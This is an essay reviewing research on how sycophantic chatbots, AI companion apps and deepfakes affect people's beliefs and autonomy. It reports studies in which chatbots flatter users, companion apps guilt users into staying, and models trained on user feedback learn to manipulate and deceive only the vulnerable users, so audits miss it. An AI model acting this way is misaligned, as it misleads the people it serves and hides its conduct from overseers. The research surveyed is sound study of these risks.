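*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared people who used an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one, or none. The ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, while the more sycophantic one left the gap between them about the same. This is some evidence that sycophancy deprives people of the moderating influence a less agreeable chatbot would have had, more than it drives them to extremes.

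A sycophantic chatbot can mislead people without telling them anything false. Suppose the saver thinks there is a 50% chance that the growth fund suits her, and that each favourable fact is twice as likely to turn up if it does. Three such facts should raise her estimate to about 89% (odds of 8 to 1), if the chatbot picked them impartially. If it picked them to please her, they are almost no evidence that the fund suits her, but she has no way of telling how it picked them.

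*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires but don't know that the chatbot is sycophantic. The more sycophantic the chatbot was, the more of these users became confident in something false. The simulations show that good reasoning is not a complete defence, but they don't measure how often this happens to real people. In an experiment reported in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. Over three rounds with a default GPT model, their confidence rose by 5.4 points on average, a small effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

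Training a model on users' approval could teach it to manipulate them as well as flatter them. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to get good ratings through manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else, so a developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show that real people lost autonomy, and it doesn't establish that any company's chatbot has learned the same tactics.

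### Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

Companion apps let people chat with an artificial friend or partner, and their makers have an interest in longer conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) audited how these apps reply when a user says goodbye. A GPT model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 farewell replies from each of six platforms, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. In some, the companion implied that the user's departure would hurt it, while in others it pressed the user with questions or carried on as though nobody had said goodbye.

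The pressure account of manipulation fits these replies well, because they make leaving unpleasant without hiding anything or requiring the user to believe anything false. The audit shows that apps send such messages, but because a model played the user, it can't show that a person would have stayed, or would have minded staying. Human friends also say "don't go yet", and some users may have chosen a companion because it seems to miss them.

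### Signs of lost autonomy in real conversations

Anthropic has looked for such effects in actual use of its chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses the term "disempowerment" for cases such as a conversation that distorts a user's grasp of reality or leads her to act against her own values. The paper separates conversations that only have the potential to disempower the user from those with signs that this happened.

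About one in 2,100 conversations (0.048%) showed signs of actual reality distortion, and about one in 5,600 (0.018%) showed signs of distorted action. Roughly one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and disempowerment was more common among vulnerable users. Software development and other technical work made up about 40% of use but accounted for very little of the risk.

For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the study estimates that about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. These rates are per conversation, so they don't show how many people are affected or whether a few people account for most cases. Transcripts also leave out most of what users do next, and they may omit other reasons for a user's decision. For example, someone who writes that she left her job on the chatbot's advice may have been planning to leave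 for a year. The analysis comes closer than the experiments to measuring lost autonomy in ordinary life, but it has no comparison group to show what these users would have believed or done without the chatbot.

### When people want advice, agreement or company

Many of these users may be getting what they want. A tired writer may welcome a ready-made sentence, and someone who has just quarrelled with her sister may want sympathy more than a verdict. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 9% of the online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy raised serious concerns, such as the validation of harmful thoughts, but other users valued being validated and compared it to established methods of psychotherapy.

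The best evidence for this reply comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which covers five studies with 3,075 people. Given a choice, most users picked a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because they thought its advice was better. Their choice seems reasonable, but a person can want each conversation without wanting the result the title describes, that talking to people comes to feel like more work.

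Reliance on flattery is harder to defend when people mistake the flattery for an impartial opinion. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described the sycophantic chatbot as objective about as often as the non-sycophantic one. Researchers could test whether people knowingly choose agreement by asking them before a conversation whether they want comfort or an honest judgement, then giving some people in each group a flattering chatbot. If flattery also changed the minds of those who had asked for honesty, it would be hard to argue that they had chosen the flattery.

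A useful test of writing assistants would show people suggestions from both sides after they had finished writing and let them revise. Keeping the text would be some evidence that the opinion in it was their own, although the earlier debriefing result suggests that many would keep it out of inertia. For companion apps, researchers could ask users each morning how long they meant to spend, randomise whether the companion pleaded with them to stay when they said goodbye, and ask the next day whether they were glad they had stayed. Extra time would be evidence of lost control if users regretted it, but would look more like ordinary socialising if they were happy with it.

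## What does a deepfake do to the people who watch it?

If the saver comes across the deepfake of the investor recommending the growth fund, she has to judge whether it is real. The video may change what she thinks of the fund or the investor even if she decides it is fake. In several experiments, people who thought a video was fake still held it against the person it showed.

### Telling fakes from real footage

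People are bad at spotting deepfakes. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) combined 56 papers with a total of 86,155 participants in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, gives the average accuracy for each medium, which can be compared with the roughly 50% that someone would get by guessing.

| Medium | Average accuracy | Plausible range | Results combined |
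|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62% | 38% to 83% | 8 |
| Video | 57% | 48% to 67% | 26 |
| Images | 53% | 42% to 65% | 18 |
| Text | 52% | 37% to 66% | 15 |
| All media | 56% | 49% to 62% | 67 |

Every range includes 50%, so Diel and colleagues describe performance as no better than chance. But the ranges are wide, and people may well have a slight ability to detect deepfakes. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still images and found almost the same average, 56.1%, but concluded that people do better than chance. The two teams differ mainly in how precisely they could estimate the average.

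Accuracy also varies widely between fakes. Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, cite an experiment in which people were right about 71% of easy video deepfakes but only 25% of very difficult ones. They did much worse than guessing on the difficult fakes because they usually took them for real footage. Some kinds of help can improve accuracy. In the meta-analysis by Diel's team, it averaged about 65% when people practised with feedback, had support from an AI or saw versions that exaggerated a fake's distortions.

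Video generators have improved a great deal since then. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of people speaking in public and 2,420 synthetic ones from seven recent generators. Viewers recognised 76.0% of the real clips, so they called at most 24% of them fake, compared with 52.6% of the synthetic ones. They could therefore tell the difference to some extent, and the paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", is a little too strong. Automated detectors did worse, performing close to chance.

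Two other recent tests had similar results. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), twenty reviewers judged real and generated videos of crises and labelled the generated ones correctly 60.3% of the time. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 viewers judged clips, half of which were real, and classified 60% correctly.

These figures are no lower than the older average for video, even though the fakes are better. Viewers may have grown more suspicious. Many of the new clips also show landscapes or disasters generated from scratch, which are not strictly deepfakes because they don't imitate a real person. The tests differ too much to establish a trend, but the results for some generators are less reassuring than the averages. Reviewers of the crisis videos recognised 68.6% of those from open-source generators, but only 45.1% from Kling and 40.7%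 from Seedance 2.0.

All of these tests ask people to look for fakes. Someone scrolling through videos on her phone usually isn't asked to look, and probably notices fewer. Her confidence in her ability to spot them is also unreliable. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), which used clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, found that overconfidence in telling such videos apart was associated with willingness to share them.

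### Damage to a politician's reputation

A viewer who takes a fake for real may not care about what it shows, so detection rates don't measure influence. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people that measured influence directly. Some saw fake videos that suggested a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal about an innocent politician, while others read text-only fakes. The videos, but not the text, substantially worsened people's attitudes and feelings towards the politician and made them less willing to vote for him or her.

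It made no difference whether the videos were deepfakes or "cheapfakes", which are made with ordinary editing tools. The damage in this experiment therefore seems to come from the video format itself. AI would matter mainly by helping propagandists produce videos of whatever scenes they want.

The politician in Dan's experiment was fictitious, so participants had no earlier opinion to draw on. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, used a real one, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission. They showed 802 Austrians one of four versions of a short clip. In the genuine version, she talks about the importance of Christianity for Europe. The other three promoted the false claim that she mainly welcomes Christian refugees. One put a false caption on the genuine clip, the cheapfake added audio from another interview, and the deepfake used a voice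 imitator and altered lip movements. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

| Version | Credibility of the video | Belief in the false claim | View of her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| False caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.37 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

People found the deepfake by far the least credible version, but they still believed the false claim more than people who saw the genuine clip did. The cheapfake misled people at least as much, perhaps because it contained words she had really spoken. Only the deepfake clearly lowered people's view of her integrity, though the difference between its effect and the cheapfake's could be due to chance. All three false versions had a caption that stated the false claim, so some of the effect may come from reading the caption rather than watching the video.

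The false belief was narrow. None of the versions changed what participants thought about European politicians in general or about the rules for refugees.

People can take in what a speaker says while doubting the recording. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) gave an educational video about viruses a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. Flaws in the synthetic versions made the video less credible, but viewers learned about as much from it.

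### Disbelieving a video and disliking the politician

Michael Hameleers and colleagues found a similar split in a longer experiment, reported in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). The experiment ran for a week in 2021 with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Petrova describes its two deepfakes in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026). In the American one, the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, seemed to give an extreme speech against immigration.

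Participants found these videos much less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinions of both politicians still fell. They fell most among people who had supported the politician, since opponents already had a low opinion. But the videos persuaded nobody of their message. Americans who watched the Pelosi video, for example, did not become more sympathetic to the riot.

*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an earlier experiment with 1,187 people in the same two countries, found that a deepfake was more credible when its message was plausible but did more damage to the politician when its message was implausible. A propagandist who only wants to hurt an opponent may therefore not need to fool many people.

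At least two things could explain why viewers who doubt a deepfake still think less of the person in it. An outrageous clip may leave them with a bad feeling about the person that lasts after they have rejected the claim. This would be consistent with Kang and Valadez (2025), *Deepfakes’ Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact*, which found that deepfakes heightened emotions across 24 experiments. A more ordinary explanation is that someone who rates a video as not very credible may still think there is some chance it's real, and even a small chance that Pelosi praised rioters gives a Democrat reason to think a little less of her.

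The experiments also produced conflicting results on whether corrections help. Dan found that a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases removed it. In the experiment by Hameleers and colleagues, fact-checks made people believe the videos even less but did not improve the politicians' reputations. This could be because the damage had different causes, though neither experiment tested this. A correction can undo the belief that an unfamiliar politician took a bribe, but it has little to correct if viewers already reject the video and still like the politician less.

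Most of the damage to Pelosi and Buma had faded by the end of the week. Among Americans, watching the video a second time deepened the damage but did not make the claims more believable. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* reports that repetition did increase belief, especially among people who get their news mainly from social media. The fake messages from Pelosi and Buma contradicted what they were known for, which may be why a second viewing did not make them more believable.

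### False memories, and the comparison with text

A deepfake can also lead people to remember an event that never happened. This matters for autonomy because people usually treat a memory as their own evidence and have no particular reason to question it. Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, asked a first-year undergraduate to make political deepfakes quickly with tools anyone can find online. They then presented invented scandals about two Irish politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, to 443 people as text, audio or video.

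*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6% of participants said they remembered the invented event after reading about it, compared with 14% for the homemade audio and video and 25% for a deepfake made with a paid service. The 443 participants were divided among the formats, so these seemingly large differences rest on small numbers of people. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text.

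The effect on voting intentions was just as uneven. In some cases the deepfakes reduced people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but this happened only to Harris, not McDonald. The audio version hurt Harris more than the paid video did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that video is what makes deepfakes powerful. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting effect on beliefs or memories. The researchers had told participants which stories were false, so this result shows that a thorough correction can work, but doesn't show that false memories disappear without one.

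Findings across the field are similarly mixed. In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 studies published up to April 2024 and found that only six had compared deepfakes with other kinds of misinformation. Two of the six found that deepfakes created no more false memories than text did. Another two found that people considered deepfakes no more credible than text, and the remaining two found them more credible and more vivid. None of the 22 studies followed up with participants. Ching and colleagues conclude that speculation about the dangers goes far beyond the evidence.

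The largest single comparison had a similar result. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), by Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger, reports two experiments with 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020, in which deepfakes were about as credible as misinformation in text or audio.

Dan's results came too late for the review and are the best evidence on the other side. Dan and Barari could both be right if video damages reputations more than other formats do but is no more likely to be believed, which the experiments with von der Leyen and Pelosi also suggest. But Dan found no difference between deepfakes and simple edits, so there is less reason to think that AI has a special power than that video does.

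Any advantage deepfakes have over text may also be shrinking. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* summarises a 2026 meta-analysis with 33,801 participants. In more recent studies, people rated AI-generated text as more accurate and credible, but were more sceptical of fake images and video.

### Watching a confession after a warning

Labelling deepfakes is the obvious remedy, and the European Union's AI Act relies on it. Most earlier research on warnings had no proper control group, so it could show whether a warning reduced a deepfake's influence but not whether any influence remained. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments that fill this gap.

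In the first two, participants watched a one-minute video that seemed to come from a hidden camera in a bar. In it, John Carter, a fictional local official, admits taking a bribe. The researchers filmed a real version with an actor and made a deepfake by putting another actor's face on it. The control group watched the real version with slot machine noise covering the confession.

Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"). The midpoint was "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone whose only evidence is a fake.

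The first experiment had 175 American participants. The control group gave an average rating of −0.40. The other group saw the deepfake after a specific warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", and averaged 0.87. In that group, 53% thought Carter was guilty and referred to the video to explain why, compared with 12% of the control group. Only 13% gave the warning as their sole reason for withholding judgement or thinking him innocent. The warned group also considered Carter less suitable for public office than the control group did.

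The second experiment had 275 participants and added the real video, a group that received no warning, and a general warning that mentioned only that deepfakes exist. The control group's average was −0.29.

| Average guilt rating | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real video | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake was as damaging as a real confession. The specific warning removed most of its effect, but the rating was still 0.91 points above the control group's.

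Clark and Lewandowsky's third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a more modern AI-generated deepfake and a less serious offence. In the video, a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confesses to her followers that she ate meat. The average rating was 2.00 for the real video without a warning and 1.04 for the deepfake with a specific warning. This experiment had no control video, so it gives weaker evidence about how much the deepfake still influenced people after the warning.

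Participants may have ignored the warning because they didn't believe it, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at people who said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned participants said so, and their average guilt rating was also 0.87. The average was 0.43 in the second experiment, where this group included people who had seen either warning, and 0.67 in the third. Around half of the people who said the video was a deepfake still relied on what it showed.

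### How irrational were the warned viewers?

Some of this influence may be reasonable. The people counted as accepting that the video was fake appear to include those who answered only "maybe yes". Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 70% chance that the confession is fake. She would put the chance of Carter's guilt at 30% without any evidence, and at 95% if the confession were real. Her estimate should then be 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 95%, or about 50%. She has taken the warning seriously and still has good reason to be more suspicious of Carter than someone who never saw the video.

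Clark and Lewandowsky identify another problem, which they call "nested fiction". Carter is a fictional person in a fictional deepfake, so participants had to imagine that he was real but that the video was fake. Anyone who lost track of this could have answered as filmgoers do when they call a character guilty, knowing that the actor has done nothing. The participants' written explanations showed no sign of such confusion, but the researchers accept that they can't rule it out.

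Some of the same researchers ran a much larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,250 people in Britain read an account of a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake of a podcast in which a supposed witness named a local politician, Christian Whittaker, as the driver. Some of these viewers first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was therefore likely to be false. The control group read only the account.

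The warning again reduced the video's influence without removing it, but the scoring exaggerates the influence that remained. Half of the guilt score came from written answers, and an answer that didn't mention Whittaker got the lowest mark. Someone who wrote that a politician had been accused but that nobody could confirm it got a middling mark. A viewer who had heard the accusation and set it aside could therefore score higher than a control participant who had never heard it.

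This can't explain the whole result, because the findings were similar when Spearing and colleagues used only the ratings. In a second experiment with another 1,250 people, they dropped the written answers, and warned viewers still rated Whittaker as more likely to be guilty than the control group did.

The second experiment also tested whether discrediting the supposed witness weakens the video's effect. A voiceover introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with convictions for fraud. Even together, the warning and the unflattering introduction removed only about half of the effect that the video had when she was introduced as a doctor and viewers got no warning.

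Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike having a gap in their understanding of an event. If viewers discard the accusation against Whittaker, they still know that somebody drove away from the accident, but they have no suspect. That would explain why a label is less effective than hoped, since it removes an explanation without replacing it. Warnings would also work better when they include an account of what really happened, but this is often impossible in the first hours after a fake appears.

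These experiments still used invented people, so the problem of nested fiction remains. The results for Pelosi and Buma don't have this problem, but the participants had judged those videos implausible on their own. A more informative experiment would put a clear label on a deepfake of a real person and include a control group that saw a harmless video of the same person.

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

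A deepfake seems to keep some of its influence even when a clear label tells viewers what they are watching. Yet if manipulation is hidden influence, as Susser and colleagues argue, such a label should prevent the deepfake from manipulating anyone who reads and believes it.

A defender of the hidden-influence account could reply that part of the influence is still hidden, because viewers know that the video is fake but don't realise that it is affecting them. This may be true of people who disbelieved the Pelosi video and liked her less afterwards. It fits Clark and Lewandowsky's participants less well, because many of them gave the confession as their reason for thinking Carter guilty. One typical explanation was "He admitted that he took the money".

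Susser and his co-authors could instead accept that the labelled video doesn't manipulate these viewers, just as they can accept that the company didn't manipulate the saver who saw the leaked email. On this view, anyone who still relies on the video is just reasoning badly. But then, if two viewers drew the same false conclusion from the same video, only the one who hadn't seen the label would count as manipulated.

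Noggle and Klenk have less trouble here because they judge the attempt. Someone who fakes a confession to make people believe in a crime that never happened acts manipulatively by both of their definitions, whether or not a platform adds a label. The experiments on warnings give these definitions some support, though experiments can't settle how to define manipulation.

Something that people know is made up can still influence them without threatening their autonomy. Readers know that a novel is fiction, and it can still change how they feel about lawyers or the sea. But a viewer who judges Carter guilty is trying to find out what he did, and by her own standards a fake confession shouldn't count. She knows from the label that the video is fake, but she governs her own judgement only if she can also disregard the confession when she judges him.

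### Doubting real footage

People who worry about deepfakes can also make the opposite mistake and take real material for fake. In the tests with crisis videos, reviewers called real footage AI-generated in 22.8% of their judgements, and viewers in *Synthetic Realities* often mistook real nature scenes for AI-generated ones. In the Irish experiment, a third of the participants judged a true news story to be fake.

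Rejecting real videos can easily become the more common error, because most videos are real. Suppose that 10 videos in 1,000 are fake, and viewers spot 53% of fakes but also reject 24% of real videos, roughly as in *DF26*. They would reject about 5 fakes and 238 real videos, so only about 2% of the videos they rejected would be fake. Both rates would probably be lower in everyday life, where people aren't looking for fakes, but the imbalance would be hard to avoid.

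Warnings about deepfakes can do harm by reducing the influence of real videos. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a general warning did not make people more likely to think that the video they had watched was a deepfake, but it lowered their guilt ratings for both the real and the fake confession. The researchers advise against general warnings for this reason. People who were falsely told that the real video was a deepfake gave an average guilt rating of 1.29, compared with 2.18 among those who received no warning. In the third experiment, the drop was smaller and could be due to chance.

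Barari and his co-authors asked Americans to sort real political videos from deepfakes. Participants often mistook a genuine video for a deepfake if it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. In WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, Lucas says that people tend to doubt a scandal that reflects badly on their own side, whatever the evidence. Because deepfakes exist, people have a respectable reason to do so.

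Politicians can take advantage of the existence of deepfakes by claiming that a genuine recording is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit they gain the "liar's dividend". Other people make such false claims too. In *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, a 2023 study of tweets about the war in Ukraine, John Twomey and colleagues found many cases of people calling real footage a deepfake. According to Ching and colleagues, this was the most common form of deepfake-related misinformation in the tweets.

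Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran the main experimental test of the liar's dividend, published in the *American Political Science Review*. In five experiments, more than 15,000 Americans read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by the politician's response. Politicians who falsely dismissed a written report as misinformation won back some support, but the tactic was largely ineffective against video.

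That is good news for anyone who relies on recordings to hold politicians to account, but it may not last. The experiments predate current video generators, and a politician's claim that a video is fake becomes easier to believe as more people see how convincing fakes can be. Voters who can't judge a recording for themselves need someone else to vouch for it, and supporters of different parties often trust different people.

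## How does a deepfake affect the autonomy of the person it depicts?

The investor in the savings company's fake video knows they never endorsed the growth fund, so the video gives them no false beliefs. But savers now see the investor recommending the fund, reporters ask about it, and silence will look like agreement. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) describes three ways a deepfake can harm the person it depicts, only one of which involves changing what that person believes.

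### Having to answer for something that never happened

The investor's situation is closest to what Rini and Cohen call illocutionary harm. Philosophers use "illocutionary" to describe things people do by speaking, such as promising or denying. Rini and Cohen illustrate the harm with a legend, almost certainly untrue, about the American politician Lyndon Johnson. Johnson tells an aide to spread a rumour that an opponent has sex with pigs. The aide objects that nobody will believe it, and Johnson replies that he just wants to make the man deny it. In a modern version, a fake video goes viral, comedians joke about it, reporters ask veiled questions, and the politician calls a press conference to deny it. Rini and Cohen think the video has harmed the politician even if everybody believes the denial.

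They say a person suffers illocutionary harm when someone illegitimately compels her to perform an unwanted speech act. They compare this to the self-criticisms that the Chinese Communist Party ordered its members to write under Mao. They argue that the harm goes beyond distress or damage to reputation because it abuses the person as a speaker. Here they follow the philosopher Rachel McKinney, who argues that pressing an innocent suspect into a confession can wrong him even if no court uses the confession.

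A deepfake can reduce a person's autonomy even when its message is true. In 2001 a tabloid published genuine photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend. De Rossi did not want to deny being gay but was not ready to talk about it, so she avoided the subject with reporters for several years. Rini and Cohen imagine that someone had instead released a deepfake in which she announced that she was gay. Respectable newspapers would have treated the announcement as news, and she would have had to confirm or deny it. She would have lost the choice of when to speak about her sexuality, and to whom.

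When people do believe a fake, the consequences can be far worse than an unwanted press conference. In 2016 somebody used only ordinary editing to cut a word from a speech by Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, then governor of Jakarta, so that he seemed to criticise the Koran rather than his opponents' use of it. He lost his office and went to prison for blasphemy.

Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, argue that private people who have to ask platforms to remove images of them suffer a harm similar to that of public figures who have to respond at press conferences. Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 people who had experienced abuse involving intimate images, which included real images as well as deepfakes. They found the platforms' reporting systems hostile and opaque, with narrow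 forms that did not fit what had happened to people.

Some people are compelled far more than others. The investor could ignore the video, and a one-line denial from a press office would take very little effort. Rini and Cohen can call this a small harm, but it doesn't seem to be a serious loss of autonomy. Their idea is more convincing when a denial would reveal something private, or when a woman has to describe a sexual image of herself to strangers before they will remove it.

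### Sexual deepfakes and virtual domination

Rini and Cohen call the harm in sexual deepfakes virtual domination. They argue that such a video invades a person's autonomy by showing her in sexual encounters she never consented to. In the long feminist debate about pornography in general, Andrea Dworkin and Catharine MacKinnon argued that it presents women as objects for men's use, while others reply that performers can choose the work and even find it empowering. That reply does not apply to these deepfakes, because neither the woman whose face appears nor the performer whose body appears has agreed to the result.

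People who request sexual deepfakes often want one of a particular woman, sometimes an acquaintance or a former girlfriend. Rini and Cohen take this as a sign that power over her is part of the appeal. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) likewise describes the videos as "visual coercion" rather than deception. One of its examples is the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, whose opponents circulated a fake pornographic video of her in 2018. Few people believed it, but it set off a flood of sexual abuse and rape threats.

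People have always been able to spread rumours or forge letters, and Rini and Cohen accept that deepfakes do not create these two kinds of harm. But they point out that deepfakes make the harms much easier to inflict. For example, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates from a sample that the chatbot Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or around 190 a minute, after it gained a one-click editing feature.

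### Who the targets are

Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) describes an RMIT University-led survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Seven per cent said they had experienced at least one form of this abuse since turning 18. The forms included making an image, sharing one and threatening to release one. The rate was 10.2% for men and 3.8% for women, though women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety.

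The figure was lower in Incogni's *Survey* of 10,000 American women, where about 1% reported AI impersonation, deepfakes, or AI-assisted stalking or monitoring. The two surveys used different questions, and neither could count people who didn't know someone had made an image of them.

Among politicians, by contrast, sexual deepfakes affect women more often than men. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, searched for sexual deepfakes of 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and found 138 women (one in 14) and 9 men (one in 500) who appeared in them or had some association with them. The Markup's *1 in 6 congresswomen targeted by AI-generated sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024) reported a higher rate among women in the US Congress.

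These results may be compatible, because Shultz counted material that can be found online and the RMIT survey counted what people knew about and were willing to report. Men may receive more threats in private, for instance from blackmailers, while strangers publish more images of women. The overall figures cannot confirm this.

### Withdrawal as a loss of choice

Almost 87% of the people in the RMIT survey who had experienced the abuse said it had affected their health, relationships, work or finances. The things people stop doing afterwards are more direct evidence about autonomy.

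*Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (Sultana, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Riya, a 23-year-old student who was active in several voluntary organisations. Other students circulated sexual images with her face on them, and the images soon reached her friends and relatives. She came under pressure to resign from every organisation, and her mother told her to give up her studies. Riya wanted to take legal action but expected that a complaint would bring publicity and retaliation. The researchers interviewed 15 women, not all of whom had been targeted, and found that people may blame a woman even when they know the images are fake. Many of the women thought silence was safer than reporting.

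Riya's reasoning was sound. She understood her situation and could see that every option was bad, so her loss of autonomy was more like coercion than manipulation. The relational account describes it well, because other people's reactions determined which choices she had left. The account also suggests that the deepfake was only part of the cause. If her university and family had blamed the students who made the images, she would have had more choices.

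Larger surveys also find that women withdraw, but they are weaker evidence about deepfakes than the headlines suggest. Davies (2026) reports in *'Virtual rape': AI and deepfakes are silencing women in public life* that a UN Women study found 41% of women had censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse and 19% had held back at work. Madhyamam Online's *Deepfakes and online abuse driving women from public life* adds that the study covered 641 journalists, activists and human rights defenders, and that 6% of them had been targets of deepfakes or other manipulated media. Even if everyone in that 6% had censored themselves, they would account for only 6 of the 41 percentage points.

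Deepfakes could also silence women who have never been targets. ntv's *Frauenrat* (2026) reports a German survey in which many women became quieter online after only hearing about other people's experiences of sexual deepfakes, threats or unwanted messages. The German Women's Council calls this "preventive self-restriction". Bariach and colleagues count such avoidance as a "negative" illocutionary harm because it stops people from saying what they might have wanted to say.

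Not everyone responds this way. One of the Bangladeshi women, who travels a lot, knew about deepfakes but kept posting her photographs because her accounts were like a diary to her. Surveys of self-censorship also rely on people's own explanations for what they didn't do. A study would measure the lost choices much better if it tracked how often women posted or stood for office before and after a fake of them appeared, and compared them with similar women who had not been targets.

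It is difficult to regain control of an image once it has spread. More than a month after authorities seized one large deepfake site, Shultz could still find 47 of its records through Google. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied three forums around the time a US law passed and another deepfake site shut down. They concluded that such events may move sexual deepfakes elsewhere without making them less common.

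### Doubting one's own past

The third harm in Rini and Cohen's paper does affect what the depicted person believes. They imagine a woman whose friend shows her a year-old video of herself, tipsy in a pub, saying terrible things about another friend. She doesn't remember it, but she can't be certain it never happened.

Gaslighting means making someone distrust her own memories and perceptions. In what Rini and Cohen call panoptic gaslighting, an abuser uses many small fakes, such as slightly altered videos of last night's party and last week's dinner, until the victim no longer trusts her memory at all. On some theories of personal identity, remembering earlier experiences is part of what makes someone the same person over time, so Rini and Cohen think this could damage her identity as well as her beliefs. She would also struggle to stand up to other people if she could not rely on her own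 version of events.

They support this with psychological experiments on doctored photographs and videos. Some participants saw edited photographs of themselves with brands they had not chosen, and many then said these brands were their favourites. Others saw fake photographs of themselves with broken pencils or unsealed envelopes, and were more likely to remember later that they had broken or opened them. In another experiment, people who saw a fake video of themselves cheating in a gambling game signed false confessions, and many invented reasons why they might have cheated.

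These experiments show that one fake can distort someone's memory of a minor event, but they did not test a long campaign. Rini and Cohen call panoptic gaslighting the most speculative of the harms they describe. Their pub example works best if the woman has never heard of deepfakes, which was more plausible when they wrote it in 2020. Someone who knows about deepfakes has a good reason to distrust the video before she distrusts herself, although she still can't be sure. Panoptic gaslighting would be a loss of autonomy because it attacks a person's ability to reason from her own experience, but there is much less evidence for it than for the effects of sexual deepfakes.

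### A wrong without a harm

Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, argues that a deepfake can wrong someone even if it has no effect on her. In a case he borrows from the philosopher Carl Öhman, a man uses a woman's public photographs to make a pornographic deepfake, with technology that guarantees she will never find out and nobody else will ever see it. The video cannot hurt her feelings, reputation or career. Kirkpatrick expects most people to think that the man has still wronged her.

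Kirkpatrick argues that a deepfake can wrong the person it depicts without harming her. He calls this a bare wronging and compares it to harmless trespass. Someone who walks through a stranger's house and leaves everything as it was has not made the owner worse off, but the owner still has an interest in being the one who decides who may enter. Kirkpatrick thinks people have a similar interest in authority over their likeness, based on a deeper interest in being the only source of the actions that others attribute to them. A deepfake violates this interest by using a person's face or voice to produce a performance she never chose to give.

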